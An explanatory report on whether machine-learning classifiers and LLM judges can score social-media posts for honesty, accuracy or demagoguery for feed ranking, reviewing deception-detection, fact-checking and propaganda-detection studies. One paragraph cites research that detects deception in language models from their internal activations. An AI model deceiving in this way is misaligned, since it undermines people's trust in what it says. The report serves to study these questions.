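# Can machine learning judge honesty and demagoguery well enough to rank content on large platforms?

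## What would it take to rank posts by honesty or demagoguery?

Feed ranking is how a social media platform chooses which posts a user sees, and in what order. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, which is machine learning models' estimate of the likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time a post will get from that user. A long-standing proposal is to rank partly by quality as well. A model would give each post a quality score, which is any number meant to express how good a post is, as distinct from how much engagement it will get. The score could measure honesty, for example, or how far the post relies on demagoguery. The platform would raise the posts that score well and downrank the others, which means showing them lower or to fewer people without removing them.

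The argument for such a score rests on a gap between what people react to and what they value. In a 2018 note quoted in Shiffman's *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people tend to react to it, including people who later say they disliked it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

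In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that platforms optimize only for engagement. Several of them worked at Instagram, which uses surveys in ranking and bars sensationalist or misleading posts from recommendation however much engagement they attract. But a platform that enforces a rule against misleading posts is already judging quality, so the accuracy of its judgments matters even if the paper is right.

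### How a feed is built

When a user opens the app, the platform gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and often posts from strangers that resemble what the user has liked before. It filters out duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts that break its rules. Models then predict how the user will react to each remaining post, a formula combines the predictions into one score, and the platform sorts the posts by that score. Some platforms filter again at the end. Meta describes a similar sequence for Facebook, where more than 100 prediction models use thousands of pieces of data about the post, its author and the user.

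The usual formula is a weighted sum. X (2026), the company that was once Twitter, writes it this way:

Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(action) is the probability that this user will take a given action on this post, such as liking it or replying to it. The company chooses a weight for each action, which is positive for likes and replies and negative for blocks and reports. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to release its weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. In the code that X published in August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, according to a blogger's AI-assisted reading, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Because the weights multiply predicted probabilities rather than counts, and rare actions need large weights to affect the score, these figures don't mean that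 one reply is worth ten likes.

Suppose three posts about rents compete for the top of one user's feed, and the platform ranks them using just those two weights, then adds a quality score between 0 and 1 with its own weight.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Engagement score | Quality score | Total with quality weight 0.4 | Total with quality weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post blaming newcomers | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
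| Joke about landlords | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Explanation of a rent bill | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Ranked by engagement alone, the angry post comes first and the explanation last. With a quality weight of 0.4, the explanation moves to first and the angry post drops to second. At 0.6, the original order is reversed. At that weight, a full point of quality counts as much as a 12-percentage-point higher chance of a reply. The weight also determines how much a mistake by the model changes a post's score. If the model wrongly gives the explanation 0.3 instead of 0.9, the explanation falls back to last under either weight.

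For an engagement term, such as the predicted chance of a reply, the platform can see whether the user replied and correct the model from millions of such outcomes a day. No comparable event shows whether a post deserved a quality score of 0.9. Someone has to decide what the score should have been, and they need a definition of quality to do that.

### Four qualities that come apart

Honesty means saying what one believes without trying to mislead, so it depends on the author's state of mind. A claim is accurate if it is true, whatever its author believes. Balance means fairly representing the serious positions on a disputed question. Demagoguery is political rhetoric that replaces argument about policy with loyalty to an in-group (the people the audience regards as its own) and blame of an out-group.

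This account of demagoguery comes from Patricia Roberts-Miller, a scholar of rhetoric at the University of Texas at Austin. Roberts-Miller (2012), in *Characteristics of Demagoguery*, complains that people commonly use the word to mean little more than effective rhetoric for a cause they dislike. Earlier scholars had tried to improve on this by looking at motive. Charles Lomas, for instance, defined demagoguery by indifference to truth and the pursuit of personal gain. Roberts-Miller (2005), in *Democracy, Demagoguery, and Critical Rhetoric*, rejects this approach because "demagogues may be perfectly sincere". One of her examples is the segregationist politician Theodore Bilbo, who pressed a plan to send all African Americans to Africa even though it made his own allies flinch. She also rejects definitions based on emotion or populism, since they would condemn most protest movements.

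Her own definition depends on how a text treats the out-group. Demagoguery frames policy as a question of how far, and by what means, to punish the out-group for the in-group's problems, taking for granted that it should be punished. Public debate then shrinks to who belongs to the in-group, how evil the out-group is and how severe the punishment should be. This definition is more useful for building a classifier than one based on motive, because a reader can look for these features in the text.

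Demagoguery is also a matter of degree. Roberts-Miller (2017), in *Demagoguery vs. democracy*, compares it to algae in a pond, harmless or even helpful in small amounts but dangerous once it crowds out everything else. She describes stages leading towards mass violence, the first of which is a lot of "us versus them" talk, possibly from several groups at once. A graded score therefore suits the concept better than a yes-or-no label. But part of the harm comes from the total amount of demagoguery, which a system that scores posts one at a time does not measure.

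Some invented posts show how the four qualities differ. A father writes that the town's tap water has failed this year's lead test. He has misread an old notice but believes what he wrote, so the post is honest but false. A candidate for the council writes that burglaries rose 50 per cent in her opponent's first year. They rose from four to six and have since fallen to two. She knows about the fall but leaves it out, so her statement is true but meant to mislead. A nurse gives three good reasons to keep a hospital open and never mentions the cost. Her post is honest, accurate and one-sided, but not demagogic. A local activist writes: "Outsiders took 312 of the 400 flats let here this year. Anyone who defends them has picked a side. How soon do they go?" The count is correct and the activist may well be sincere, but the post is demagogic because the activist treats the newcomers' guilt as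 settled and asks only when they will be removed.

A system that checked only whether claims were true would downrank the father but not the candidate or the activist. The activist is not an unusual case. Roberts-Miller notes that demagoguery can look rational and supply plenty of numbers, and cites Harry Laughlin's report for the 1924 U.S. Immigration Act. The appearance of balance is also an unreliable guide. She argues that saying "both sides do it" can itself serve demagoguery when it equates a single act of violence with mass violence, or criticism with hate speech. Real balance depends on which positions are serious, and people who disagree about an issue often disagree about that too.

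### What a system can look at

A ranking system can use a post's content, its author's record and its readers' reactions. Meta's list of signals for Facebook includes all three. The content signals include the topic, what a photo shows, how much of the post is identical to other posts, and whether independent fact-checkers have rated it false. The author signals include confirmed violations of the rules, and the reaction signals include likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

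How much each kind of evidence helps depends on the quality being judged. The wording of the activist's post is enough to judge it. For the candidate's post, a reader needs the later burglary figures to see that it misleads, and evidence such as an earlier post quoting those figures to see that she knew about them. Neighbours who reply to the father with this year's test results could expose his mistake within the hour, but their replies would not show whether he was sincere. Each source also has a weakness. A new account has no record, an old record may no longer be relevant, and readers can organise to praise or bury a post for reasons unrelated to its quality.

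Shiffman offers Google Search as the precedent for ranking by quality. Google publishes criteria for good and bad pages, including expertise, reputation and clear information about who is responsible for the content, and builds models that estimate how well a page meets them. Much of the evidence these models use is structural, such as how many links point to a page. Shiffman's evidence that this works is thin. She compares a misinformation rate of 2 per cent in conspiracy-related searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with a figure of about 1 per cent for Facebook as a whole in 2016. The Bing figure covers only searches especially likely to return misinformation, while the Facebook figure is an average for the whole service. The method also transfers imperfectly to a feed, because new posts have not had time to collect links.

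Two kinds of model can judge the content itself. A classifier assigns a label or a probability to a piece of content, such as "insult, 0.8". Engineers usually train it on many examples that people have labelled. An LLM judge is a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, that receives written criteria in its prompt and scores a post against them or picks the better of two posts. A platform can change how an LLM judge scores posts by rewriting the criteria, whereas changing a classifier usually requires new examples.

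Researchers test both against labels that they treat as correct, known as ground truth, which usually come from human raters. Suppose that raters read 1,000 posts and find 100 of them demagogic. A classifier flags 120 posts, and the raters agree with 80 of those flags. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of the demagogic posts that it found, is 80/100, or 0.80. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

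F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy would make this classifier look better, because it labels 94 per cent of the posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 90 per cent.

A classifier that outputs probabilities needs a threshold for flagging posts. A lower threshold raises recall by catching more of the target, but it usually reduces precision because it also flags more innocent posts. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. JOPR describes a spam filter at X that favours recall over precision for posts by strangers. Wrongly hiding a stranger's post matters less than hiding one from an account the user chose to follow.

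### What "well enough" means

A quality score used to rank posts has to agree with careful human judgment, make errors that people can tolerate at the scale of a large platform, and keep working once authors know about it.

The easiest test for researchers to run is whether a model agrees with human raters, but its value depends on who the raters are. In a lecture reported by the University of Scranton (2019), Roberts-Miller said that people are more likely to trust someone they see as in-group, even on matters unrelated to the group. Raters who all support one party may therefore miss demagoguery on its behalf, and a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would earn an F1 of 1 while repeating their bias. Careful judgment requires at least a written definition, enough context to apply it, and raters from opposing sides. Even then, raters sometimes disagree, so a fair test compares how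 often the model disagrees with them to how often they disagree with one another. Honesty poses a further difficulty because neither the raters nor the model can observe what a post's author believes.

Facebook alone ranks posts for more than two billion people, so even a low error rate means many misjudged posts. Wrongly downranking a post is milder than wrongly removing it, because the post stays on the platform, but the author is less likely to notice. The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Roberts-Miller (2005) warns that standards of "reasonable" discourse have often excluded groups that were already marginalised, whether or not anyone intended it. A model that confused anger with demagoguery would repeat this exclusion automatically, and its overall F1 score could still be respectable.

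Another problem is gaming, which means raising a score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. Arcamona and colleagues observe that creators adapt their work to ranking systems, so ranking affects what people make as well as what they see. Engagement formulas already have this problem. When predicted replies earn a post many points, authors have a reason to beg for replies. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that do this, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's reading of the company's public code. A labelled post is supposed to lose its points for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched on this final step.

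A quality score would give authors a new target. The activist with the 400 flats could add a source for the figures, adopt a calmer tone and mention an opposing view, while still demanding that the newcomers leave. Google and Meta have responded to this risk differently. Google publishes its quality criteria, which lets outsiders examine them but also lets authors write to them. Meta discloses less about the signals it uses to demote posts than about its other signals. This is meant to make abuse harder, but it also gives honest authors less information about why a post was demoted.

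## Can a model tell whether a writer is honest?

A platform cannot see what an author believes, so a model that scores a post's honesty has to either infer the belief from the words or measure something related to honesty that is easier to observe.

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people can tell lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports covering 24,483 people who had no training or special equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. The best of 292 groups averaged 73 per cent. Most participants watched short recordings, so they could judge the speaker's face and voice as well as the words.

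*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives two possible explanations for such poor results. People may rely on the wrong cues, such as seeming incompetent, which they strongly associate with lying. Or there may be few valid cues to find. A classifier trained on thousands of known lies could learn better cues than people use, but it couldn't make up for a lack of valid ones.

### What classifiers achieve

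*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies from written or transcribed words. The review found 289 reports and pooled the results of 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4 per cent, assuming half the statements are lies. That is well above the human average, but about the same as trained people achieve when they code statements by hand for features such as the amount of detail.

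More advanced models have hardly raised the figure. Medium-sized language models such as BERT, when trained specifically to detect lies, beat simple statistical methods by 3.5 percentage points. Large language models did 1.2 points worse than the simple methods, probably because most researchers only prompted them without training them for the task. Only 12 reports tested large language models, and the literature search ended in March 2025, so the review does not cover the models of 2026.

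The lies in these datasets are also unlike most political posts. About 42 per cent of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and another 16 per cent with accounts of past experiences. The researchers could verify what was true in only 12 per cent, for instance by asking people to describe an object or a video. In 38 per cent, they told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. Another 26 per cent inferred whether a text was honest from indirect evidence, including the opinions of human raters, who are poor at spotting lies.

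A quarter of all the reports use the same set of reviews. The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. A classifier can therefore score well by learning how those workers write, without learning anything about lying.

Loconte and colleagues also found that models were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Only 24 per cent of the models were tested this way. In some earlier studies accuracy fell to chance when the type of lie changed, for example when a model trained on false opinions had to judge false statements about the speaker's plans. When lies or truths made up 90 per cent of the statements, the models were right about 84 per cent of the time, while a program that always chose the more common label would have been right 90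 per cent of the time.

### Separating lies from errors

When a liar says something false, the error may reveal the lie. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) designed a test that removes this clue in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* They treat a text as deceptive if it contradicts what its author believes, whether or not the text is true.

For the English version, 422 people in the United Kingdom each saw five pairs of opposing statements, such as "Camels store fat in their humps" and "Camels store water in their humps". They chose the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed their choice and gave their reasons. Each then wrote two short arguments, one for the belief and one against it, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said they would post the texts in a public forum. If a participant wrongly believed that camels store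 water in their humps, their argument that camels store fat there was accurate but deceptive.

The researchers asked participants about their beliefs before they wrote because an earlier German version had asked afterward, when some might have come to believe the position they had just defended.

After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 402 honest and 402 deceptive texts in English. They trained classifiers on 654 of these and kept the other 150, which were on different topics, for the final test. They gave large language models the same texts with a prompt explaining that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. For comparison, they ran the same models on older datasets. The table shows the percentage of texts that five of the models classified correctly in the final tests.

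| Model | Arguments for and against a belief | Opinions on moral issues | Short statements on any topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on language cues | 50 | 74 | 58 |
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 53 | 78 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 51 | 62 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 52 | 55 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 47 | 51 | 63 |

Every model scored close to chance on the arguments about beliefs. A test of 150 texts could miss a slight ability, since luck alone often shifts the result by 4 points. But the models did no better on the other 654 texts, scoring 48 to 52 per cent, and results on the German versions were similar.

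The large language models mostly classified authors as honest. GPT-4o-mini flagged only 9 per cent of the deceptive arguments but 16 per cent of the honest ones. When asked to reason step by step, the smaller models flagged more arguments but were no more accurate. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not do substantially better. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers did little to tune them.

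In its explanations, Mistral-7B often treated factual accuracy as evidence of honesty, despite the instruction in its prompt. One participant, who believed that camels store fat, argued that they store water and called fat storage a common misconception. Mistral-7B wrongly judged that the participant was honestly correcting a mistake.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes came largely from patterns specific to particular datasets. In the dataset of moral opinions, honest authors wrote longer texts and used "I" more often, but neither pattern appeared in the arguments about beliefs. A standard software measure of how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty in the moral opinions but, very weakly, with lying in the short statements. When the researchers put four labelled examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 55 to 80 per cent on the moral opinions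 but fell from 52 to 50 per cent on the arguments about beliefs.

Some older results may still be real. For example, people who lie about a moral opinion may write less and avoid "I". But a platform would need cues that hold across all kinds of posts, and the reported cues change or vanish from one dataset to the next.

### Why the words may carry no signal

A text helps to identify a liar only if liars are more likely, or less likely, than honest people to write it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

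Odds of deception after reading = odds before reading × P(text | deceptive author) / P(text | honest author)

If deceptive and honest authors are equally likely to write the text, the fraction equals 1, and reading the text doesn't change the probability that its author is honest. A more capable model can estimate the fraction more accurately, but the true value is still 1.

Suppose a thousand people post the same false warning about tap water on social media. Some believe it, and others know it is false and want to cause alarm. The posts are identical, so a model given only the text must give them all the same honesty score.

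Deception may be similarly hard to detect in arguments. Someone who invents an experience has to make up details, but someone who argues for a position they don't hold can borrow the reasons its real supporters give. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that this is why they found no trace of deception in the deceptive texts they studied. Their explanation is a plausible guess, and it matters here because so many political posts are arguments.

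One weakness of the experiment is that participants were following instructions and lost nothing if they were caught, so they may have been debating more than lying. Writers with a reputation or money at stake might write differently, and would have more reason to edit carefully.

Loconte and colleagues provide the best evidence that earlier successes were not all artefacts, because accuracy does not collapse in studies with verifiable labels. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they estimate 82 per cent accuracy where the truth was clear and verifiable, against 88 per cent where researchers relied on participants to lie as told. For models tested on a separate dataset, the estimate is 76 per cent. These figures include datasets with uneven numbers of lies and truths, so they are not directly comparable with the pooled 74.4 per cent, but they would be hard to explain if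 words never carried any signal.

The two sets of findings are compatible if the signs of lying in a text depend on the kind of lie. People describing an object they have never seen have to invent details, which people defending a view they don't hold usually don't need to do. A classifier may therefore help detect fake reviews or invented eyewitness accounts, though it would still make many mistakes. For political argument, the evidence gives little reason to expect it to do better than guessing.

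A language model's internal activations can give researchers evidence of deception that a platform doesn't have for a human author. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with up to 14 billion parameters. The best classifiers told deceptive arguments from honest ones with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

### Checking the claims instead

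Automated fact-checking tests whether the claims in a post are true, not whether the writer believes them. It usually has three steps. Suppose the council candidate who reports the 50 per cent rise in burglaries but not the later fall also says that her opponent doesn't care about safety. The system first picks out the claim that evidence could settle, which is the one about burglaries. It then searches for evidence and finds the police figures. Finally, it compares the claim with the figures, which confirm the rise, and returns a verdict of "true".

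Each step can fail. In this example all three succeed, yet the misleading post passes.

The accuracy of a model's verdicts depends heavily on the evidence it has. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0. The study compared their verdicts on more than 6,000 claims with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

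Without outside evidence, the standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six labels. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the labels were equally common. The models could answer that they lacked enough information, which probably lowered their scores. Models built for step-by-step reasoning scored little better. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles on these claims were on the web.

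DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. GPT-4o's F1 score rose to as high as 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so in most cases the model only had to find the right summary and repeat the verdict. This is useful on platforms where the same false claims recur, but it doesn't help with claims that no fact-checker has examined yet.

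The choice of labels also makes a large difference. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, divided PolitiFact's scale into two classes, misinformative and not. Their best system, built on GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.79 on 1,165 claims from 2021 to 2024. The two studies used different claims and calculated F1 differently, so the gap between their scores doesn't exactly measure the effect of the labels. Still, sorting claims into two classes is plainly easier than choosing between "True" and "Mostly true".

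The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may do considerably better. Both studies also used claims that PolitiFact had chosen to check. Journalists choose claims that are prominent and possible to investigate, so the results may not apply to ordinary posts, such as one about a local road closure.

Evidence from 2026 comes closer to real use. On X, users can reply to a post to ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports an experiment by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

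Grok-3 matched the professionals about as well as they matched each other, which can be read as a success. But if experts disagree on two posts in five, a platform that treats one expert's verdicts as ground truth will train its model to make judgments that other experts could dispute.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok judged 40 per cent of the posts it answered about to be true, 38 per cent false and 20 per cent mixed, and it declined to judge the rest. They then asked a second AI system, from Perplexity, about a sample of these posts. Among the posts it could resolve, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. At least one system was therefore wrong on 16 per cent of the "true" verdicts and 20 per cent of the "false" ones. Both could also be wrong where they agreed, since they may rely on the same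 flawed source. Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or provided a link, which gave users little help in checking them.

A platform shouldn't treat readers' doubts as evidence that a post is false. In the same data, Grok judged 51 per cent of the posts that received a clear verdict to be true, so downranking posts because many readers had questioned them would demote true posts about as often as false ones.

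### What fact-checking leaves out

The first step of fact-checking usually excludes opinions. Someone who privately thinks the council has done well can write "The council has betrayed this town", and the sentence contains no figure or event to look up. A post can be full of insincere opinions and contain nothing that a fact-checking system can mark as false.

Selective truth passes the first step but is hard to judge at the last. The candidate's claim is accurate but misleads by leaving something out. To catch this, a system would have to work out what readers are likely to conclude, look for facts that undermine that conclusion and decide whether the candidate should have mentioned them. A "mixed" verdict can cover such cases, but people disagree about when to use it. When two people sorted Grok's answers into four categories, they agreed on 84 per cent of them. On the answers that both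 regarded as a clear "true" or "false", they agreed 99 per cent of the time. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about partial truths, which a skilled deceiver would want to use.

The second step fails on breaking news for lack of evidence. Bayiz and colleagues saw this effect by accident, because their news archive reached back only to January 2024 and about three-quarters of their claims were older. For those claims, the system fetched recent articles on similar topics, and GPT-4o did worse with these articles than with none. Articles improved its verdicts on claims from 2024, which the archive covered. A post about an explosion ten minutes ago has the same problem as the old claims, because the relevant reports don't exist yet. By the time they do, the feed may already have shown the post to most of the people who will see it.

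A system can withhold a verdict when evidence is missing, but the ranking formula still has to rank the post. Giving unchecked posts a neutral score lets false rumours spread freely in their first hours, while giving them a low score hides accurate eyewitness reports along with the rumours.

### Rating the source

A platform could instead score the outlet that a post links to. This takes much less work, since one rating covers everything the outlet publishes, including new stories as soon as they appear. NewsGuard employs journalists to assess news sites and scores each site's reliability from 0 to 100. A language model could in principle extend such ratings to the many sites that no journalist has assessed.

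To trust the model's ratings, a platform would need to know how closely they match experts' ratings, and whether the model rates one political side's outlets higher when experts rate both sides' outlets equally. DeVerna and colleagues provide indirect evidence about partisan tilt. They examined which sources search-equipped models cited when checking claims from PolitiFact, and measured each site's political leaning by whether mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. The models' citations leaned strongly towards sites that Democrats shared.

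That result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the models misjudge outlets. Choosing a page to cite is a different task from rating the site, and the choice also depends on what the search engine returns. The leaning score describes a site's audience, and a site with a mostly Democratic audience may be accurate. If reliable sites have more Democratic readers, even a fair system would cite sites with Democratic audiences more often. A proper test would have the model rate left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that experts scored equally, and check whether its ratings differed. Even that would show only whether the model agreed with the experts, who may be politically biased too.

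A more basic limit of outlet ratings is that many posts in a social feed link to nothing. When a post does link to an article, the rating covers the article and not what the poster says about it. Someone can link to a reliable report on burglary figures and summarize it falsely, and the post will still get the newspaper's good score. A small site with a poor rating can also be the first to publish a true story.

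### Re-ranking a feed by credibility

Bayiz and colleagues proposed using automated claim-checking for ranking. They define a post's credibility as the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would say it is not misinformative. This measures expected human opinion about the post's accuracy and does not consider what the author believes.

They estimate it from two sources. The first is Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on X add notes to posts and rate one another's notes. The second is a label from GPT-4o, which for recent posts can consult news articles. The label is 1 if the model considers the post acceptable and 0 if it considers it misinformative, and it carries as much weight as ten human ratings:

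Credibility = (favourable ratings + 10 × model's label) / (all ratings + 10)

Suppose a post has 30 ratings, of which 12 support it. If the model approves of the post, its credibility is 22/40, or 0.55. If the model doesn't, its credibility is 12/40, or 0.30. The model would hardly matter if the post had 1,000 ratings, but if it had none, the model alone would set its credibility at either 1 or 0.

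The formula treats an unhelpful rating as disagreement with the note's verdict on the post, which may be wrong for some volunteers. Wack and Warren quote X's explanation that raters often marked notes defending a post as unhelpful because the post didn't need a note. Those raters may well have thought the post was fine, but the formula counts them as thinking it wasn't.

The second part of the proposal changes the order of the feed. It doesn't need the platform's own scores, so it could run in a browser extension. For each possible order, it weighs the credibility of the posts that the user will probably see against the disruption to the original order:

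Cost = α × total places moved − expected credibility seen

Moving a post from tenth place to third moves it seven places and pushes seven other posts down by one, for a total of 14 places. A high α keeps the feed close to the original, while an α near zero sorts it almost entirely by credibility. Expected credibility gives more weight to posts near the top because the formula assumes that the user has a fixed chance of stopping after each post.

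Bayiz and colleagues tested the method on simulated feeds. For each feed they picked a random moment, took the 100 latest posts from the Community Notes data and kept the 50 with the most likes, in order of likes. They repeated this 500 times for each year from 2021 to 2024. As they increased the weight on credibility, the expected credibility of what a user would see rose and its popularity fell. They compared each result with the best trade-off available to someone who knew the exact number of likes. For a user who reads about five posts, their method came within 4 per cent of that trade-off on both measures. For a user who reads about 20, the gap was larger, at most about 7 per cent.

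These figures show that the reordering is efficient, not that it makes people better informed. No real users took part, and a fixed number of likes stood in for engagement. Every post came from the Community Notes data, so the feeds contained only posts that someone had thought worth a note, and few of the jokes and family photos that fill a normal feed. More importantly, Bayiz and colleagues measured the improvement with the same credibility scores they used to sort the posts. If GPT-4o scored a false post as credible, moving that post up counted as a gain. The simulation therefore cannot measure the true benefit, which depends on how accurate the scores are.

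### How much of honesty the substitutes capture

Claim-checking measures whether a claim is accurate, but a false claim is dishonest only if its author knows it is false. A father who misread an old notice about lead in the tap water is treated the same as someone who invented a test result. This may be acceptable if the aim is to limit harm, since a false warning does the same harm whoever writes it. But it would be wrong for the platform to tell the father it had found him dishonest.

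His later behaviour could reveal more. If neighbours show him this year's results and he corrects the post, he was probably sincere. If he repeats the warning every week, he is less likely to be sincere, though he may distrust the test. A series of fact-checks on one author can therefore provide some evidence about what he believes that a single post cannot. Gathering that evidence would require a record of the author's posts and proof that the corrections had reached him.

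Source ratings come closer to measuring how much an outlet cares about the truth. An outlet that regularly verifies its stories and corrects its mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't, even before anyone has checked today's article. But a rating averages over many writers and stories, so it is weak evidence of any one writer's sincerity and no evidence of the sincerity of the person who shares the link.

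The candidate would score well under both methods, because her figure is correct and she could link to the police report that contains it. A platform that ranked by these methods could fairly call the result an accuracy score or a source score, but calling it an honesty score would give her credit for honesty that she had not earned.

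## Can a model recognise demagoguery and manipulative rhetoric?

Demagoguery ought to be easier for a model to judge than honesty. Roberts-Miller defines it by how a text treats an out-group, which a reader can see, rather than by what the author believes. But the main tests of models measure persuasion techniques or populism, which only partly overlap with demagoguery as she defines it.

### Marking techniques and grading speeches

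To measure persuasion techniques, annotators read a text, mark each passage that uses a technique from a fixed list, and name the technique. Researchers often call this work propaganda detection. The usual lists have 14 to 25 techniques. Some concern wording, such as name-calling and loaded language (words with a strong emotional charge). Others concern reasoning. A false dilemma offers two choices when there are more, a straw man distorts an opponent's position, and whataboutism answers a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults.

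Coders measure populism by grading each speech as a whole. The best-known collection of these grades is the Global Populism Database, which covers speeches by presidents and prime ministers in dozens of languages. It defines populism as a view of politics as a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. A 0 means little or no populism, a 1 means clear populism that is mild or comes and goes, and a 2 means strong populism throughout.

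Both methods miss what makes the activist's post about the 400 flats demagogic, which is that it takes the newcomers' guilt for granted. An annotator would probably mark "Anyone who defends them has picked a side" as a false dilemma, but the list has no label for presuming guilt. A populism coder would grade the post near 0 because its villains are tenants, not an elite. Yet a union leader who says that billionaires have bought parliament, and proposes a cap on donations, could get a high grade for populism while arguing about policy.

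Persuasion techniques are also common in ordinary politics. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) collected Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts, all on contentious subjects. Between 46 and 59 per cent of the sentences, depending on the language, contained at least one of 25 techniques. A platform that downranked every post containing a technique would therefore demote much normal political argument.

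### Technique detection from 2020 to 2026

The standard benchmark, from the SemEval 2020 research competition, consists of 536 English news articles in which annotators marked 8,981 uses of propaganda techniques. In one task, teams received the marked passages and had to identify which of 14 techniques each one used. The best system, built on the language model RoBERTa, reached an F1 of about 0.62.

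Large language models did not immediately improve on this approach. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six of the techniques, and none of them beat an older system based on RoBERTa.

*Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) compared the two kinds of model more broadly. Masked language models, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, learn by filling in missing words, and engineers then train them for a particular task. Causal language models, such as GPT and Gemini, learn by predicting the next word, and users can simply prompt them. The best models of each kind had almost the same F1 score, 0.632 for DeBERTa V3 Large and 0.636 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

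The paper presents these scores as new records on the 2020 task, but they come from a modified version of it. The models were given a whole article and had to list the techniques that occurred anywhere in it, without matching each technique to a passage.

Other work from 2026 set different tasks. Piskorski and colleagues prompted five large language models to sort sentences into six broad strategies, such as distraction and attacks on reputation. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for fact-checkers whose classifier, developed in 2023 and 2024, looks for 23 techniques. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) required models to name the technique and find the exact passage that uses it. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026)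 included the simplest task, deciding whether a sentence contains any technique at all.

| Test | What the model had to do | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2020 | Name the technique in a marked passage | System built on RoBERTa | 0.62 |
| Creanga and colleagues | List the techniques in an article | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.64 |
| Piskorski and colleagues | Assign six strategies to sentences | Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.40 (Bulgarian) |
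| Milner and colleagues | Identify 23 techniques in nine languages | The tool's own classifier | 0.24 or 0.42 |
| Afroz and colleagues | Find passages in Indian news and name the technique | Mistral Small 3.2, trained for the task | 0.41 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Say whether an English sentence contains any technique | Qwen2.5-7B, trained for the task | 0.74 |

These figures don't form a trend, because the tasks differ so much. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) shows how much the task can affect the score. For six common techniques from an earlier version of the SemEval articles, F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when the task was to find the right sentence instead of the exact phrase.

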